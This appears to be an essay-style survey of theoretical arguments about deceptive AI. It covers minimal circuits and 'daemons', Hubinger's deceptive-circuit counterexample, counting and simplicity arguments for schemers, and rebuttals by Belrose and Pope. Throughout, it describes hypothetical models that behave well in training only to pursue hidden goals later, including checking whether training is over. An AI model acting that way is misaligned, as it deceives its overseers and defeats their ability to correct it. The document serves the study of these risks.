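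*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024) raises the difficulty that the argument depends on a gap between the computing power needed to use a prior and the power needed to understand it well enough to control it. According to a reply, a malign hypothesis must indeed run a more efficient algorithm than the search that contains it, but such gaps are normal because algorithms for the same problem often differ greatly in efficiency.

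### Goals inside the smallest circuit

*Open question: are minimal circuits daemon-free?* (Christiano, 2018) asks whether selecting only for computational efficiency would avoid "daemons", algorithms with goals of their own that predict well only because this happens to serve those goals. Some of a daemon's gates would have to compute whether to predict well. On the task, the answer is always yes, so a constant could replace those gates, leaving a smaller circuit that could never choose to predict badly.

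For this reason, Christiano suspected that the smallest circuits contain no daemons, but he had no proof. "Daemon" has no precise definition, and a daemon's gates could be so entangled with the rest of the circuit that no efficient procedure could remove them. A proof would therefore have to show that a smaller circuit exists without giving an efficient way to construct it.

Search is an example of how differently program size and circuit size measure this kind of reasoning. Suppose a system faces one of 1,024 situations and must choose the best of 2²⁰ plans. Scoring a plan takes 2,000 bits as a program or 1,000 gates as a circuit. A program can loop over the plans, so it needs little more than 2,000 bits. A table of the best plan for each situation takes 20,480 bits.

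A circuit can't loop, so searching in the same way takes a copy of the scoring gates for every plan, or about a billion gates. A circuit for the table needs at most about 61,000 gates. The search circuit is therefore much larger than the table circuit, even though the search program is much shorter than the table. The table grows with the number of situations, while the search circuit hardly changes. If the table uses a simple selector circuit, searching takes fewer gates once there are more than about 17 million situations.

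*Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (Hubinger, 2019) bases a counterexample on tasks too varied for a lookup table to handle. One task might be to classify an image using a training set supplied with it. Hubinger assumes that the smallest circuit for all the tasks searches for a policy (a way of choosing actions) and then runs it. He also assumes that the search finds a deceptive policy on at least one task.

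The construction joins all the tasks into one large task, whose starting state determines which original task the system faces. Reaching a given average score is the same requirement as before, so the same circuit is still the smallest one that meets it. That circuit runs a deceptive policy for some starting states.

Selecting for a small circuit doesn't prevent this, because the fastest search doesn't necessarily find the fastest policy. The search might look for simple policies instead, and Hubinger argues that the simplest policy for a hard task is likely to be an optimiser with a simple goal of its own. Such a policy spends time checking whether training is over, which would count against it if the selection applied to the policy directly. Here the circuit needs no extra gates for the deceptive cases, because they come from a search that the task already requires.

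Commenters on Hubinger's post point out that the argument depends heavily on its assumptions. The proof works for any property in place of deceptiveness, so it only shows that a bad case in a set of tasks becomes a bad case in a single task. Another commenter doubts that the smallest circuit would search. People train models because they can't write the best policy directly, but the smallest circuit could be a policy that nobody knows how to write.

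Hubinger replies that storing answers becomes impractical for a large enough set of tasks, such as finding the minimum of any convex function. The commenter agrees that a table of stored answers would fail there, but expects good heuristics to need less computation than a general search. Known lower bounds on circuit size are far too weak to settle this disagreement for a realistic task. The counterexample therefore shows that keeping a circuit small does not automatically prevent deception, but it does not provide an example of a small circuit that is deceptive.

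### Counting models that pretend

Similar arguments are common in discussions of real neural networks. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022) and *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) discuss models that perform well in training because this serves some later goal. Carlsmith calls such models schemers. His counting argument is that a wide range of long-term goals could lead a model to scheme, while a model that behaves well without scheming needs a fairly specific goal. A related simplicity argument is that a schemer's goal can be very simple, because almost any goal gives it a reason to do well in training.

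The universal prior makes the assumptions easier to see. Suppose every model contains the same general planner. An honest model needs h more bits to specify its developers' aims. A schemer needs s more bits for reasoning about training, and any bits can then serve as its goal. If a fraction q of those goals leads to scheming, the odds of a schemer against an honest model are

q × 2^(h − s).

With q = ½, h = 100 and s = 20, the odds are 2⁷⁹ to one. But a model that already has a concept of its developers' aims only needs to point to it. Picking one concept out of a million takes 20 bits, which lowers h to 20 and the odds to one half. The conclusion depends almost entirely on h and s, which nobody has measured. A commenter in the same debate argues that s should be small for a very capable AI, because it can already plan and deceive.

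Scheming also takes extra computation, because the model has to track both the truth and its deception. Doubling the running time adds only one bit to Kt, so it barely changes odds of 2⁷⁹. But if scheming adds 10% to a circuit of a million gates, the circuit's description grows by about two million bits. An argument from program size that schemers are likely can therefore fail if we measure circuit size instead.

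*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) objects that the same reasoning would predict that networks never generalise. Their example is a network trained on 992 of the 100 million possible additions of four-digit numbers. Nearly all the functions that fit the training answers get most of the other sums wrong, but the network still learns to add.

Some networks that training could reach generalize badly. Tom Goldstein and colleagues, whom Belrose and Pope cite, deliberately trained networks to fail on new data. These networks fitted their training set almost perfectly but did little better than chance on the test set, while ordinary training with the same training data reached 98.5% test accuracy. Belrose and Pope conclude that not knowing which possibility will occur doesn't justify treating them all as equally likely.

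Respondents to the essay accept that counting functions gives absurd results, and propose counting programs or weight settings instead. Counting programs favors short ones, because the bits a short program leaves unused can take any value. In the addition example, storing 992 arbitrary answers takes about 14,200 bits. All the programs that store those answers, whatever they do on other questions, have a combined prior weight of about 2⁻¹⁴²⁰⁰, while a 100-bit program for addition has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Counting programs therefore correctly predicts that the learner will add.

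The parody doesn't refute this version of the counting argument, because an overfitted network needs a list of its training answers and a schemer doesn't. A schemer computes good answers by a rule, as an honest model does, and its later bad behaviour follows from its goal.

Belrose and Pope have a stronger objection to the assumption that a planner is separate from its goal. They argue that training a whole network for a particular task usually works better than combining reusable modules, and that a "goal" may be only our summary of many learned habits. In that case h and s don't describe parts of the network, so the formula has nothing to count. They also argue that networks favour functions whose outputs change gradually, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour abruptly in response to a subtle cue. But networks can learn modular addition, whose output also jumps, so this bias can't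 rule out every abrupt rule.

Belrose also says it would be a shock if networks' preference for simple functions had anything to do with Kolmogorov complexity. The evidence doesn't support so strong a claim, since the most common functions in Valle Pérez and colleagues' random networks had low estimated complexity.

*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) explains the difficulty with Bertrand's paradox. The probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of an inscribed equilateral triangle is 1/3 if we choose the chord's endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose its midpoint at random along a random radius, and 1/4 if we choose its midpoint at random inside the circle. Similarly, the question of how many possible AI goals are friendly has no definite answer until we specify how training selects a system.

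A critic replies that friendly systems would be a tiny fraction under almost any choice of prior, including random weights for a huge transformer. The post's author considers random weights a more reasonable starting point than abstract goals, but compares them with random DNA. Very few DNA sequences would produce an animal with legs, yet evolution has produced legs many times. Counting possible weights therefore gives limited evidence unless we also know what training selects for.

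### Deep learning as a search for programs

*Deep learning as program synthesis* (Furman, 2026) proposes that training succeeds because it is a practical way to search for simple programs. Some of the evidence comes from networks that researchers have reverse-engineered. A network that groks modular addition represents numbers as positions on a circle and adds their angles. InceptionV1, an image classifier, detects dog heads by combining detectors for eyes, snouts, fur and tongues, and it reuses the same edge detectors for many kinds of object.

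Furman accepts that these cases show only what networks can learn, and that such clear results are rare. He says they may be rare because researchers are looking at the wrong level, just as someone who could only measure the transistors in a games console would have trouble finding the program it was running.

Furman treats Solomonoff's theory as the ideal of learning, but he defines a program as a composition of small pieces that each take only a few inputs, which leads to Boolean circuits. He treats circuits and other models of computation as equivalent, although program size and circuit size can differ greatly. He also cites evidence that some functions a deep network can compute with a moderate number of units need exponentially many in a shallow one. This supports the idea that networks prefer functions with efficient circuits, but leaves open whether they prefer short programs that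 run slowly.

In the discussion of the post, Furman points out that two networks can compute the same function and still change differently under further training, because training acts on the weights. A commenter asks whether a function's prior could be the probability that random weights compute it. Furman thinks this may be about 80% of the answer, but adds that random weights would sometimes produce a function that looks patternless yet has a short program, which gradual training would almost never find.

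The architecture also affects how much extra reasoning adds to a model's description. A network with a fixed number of layers does the same amount of computation whatever it has learned, so extra reasoning adds no running time if it fits within those layers. Looping over a million plans in a single pass would need far more room than most networks have. A model that writes out intermediate steps reuses its weights at each step, so it may need few additional weights to run a long search. If such a model used these steps to work out when to deceive, its exceptions would add little to its description, as they would in a program.
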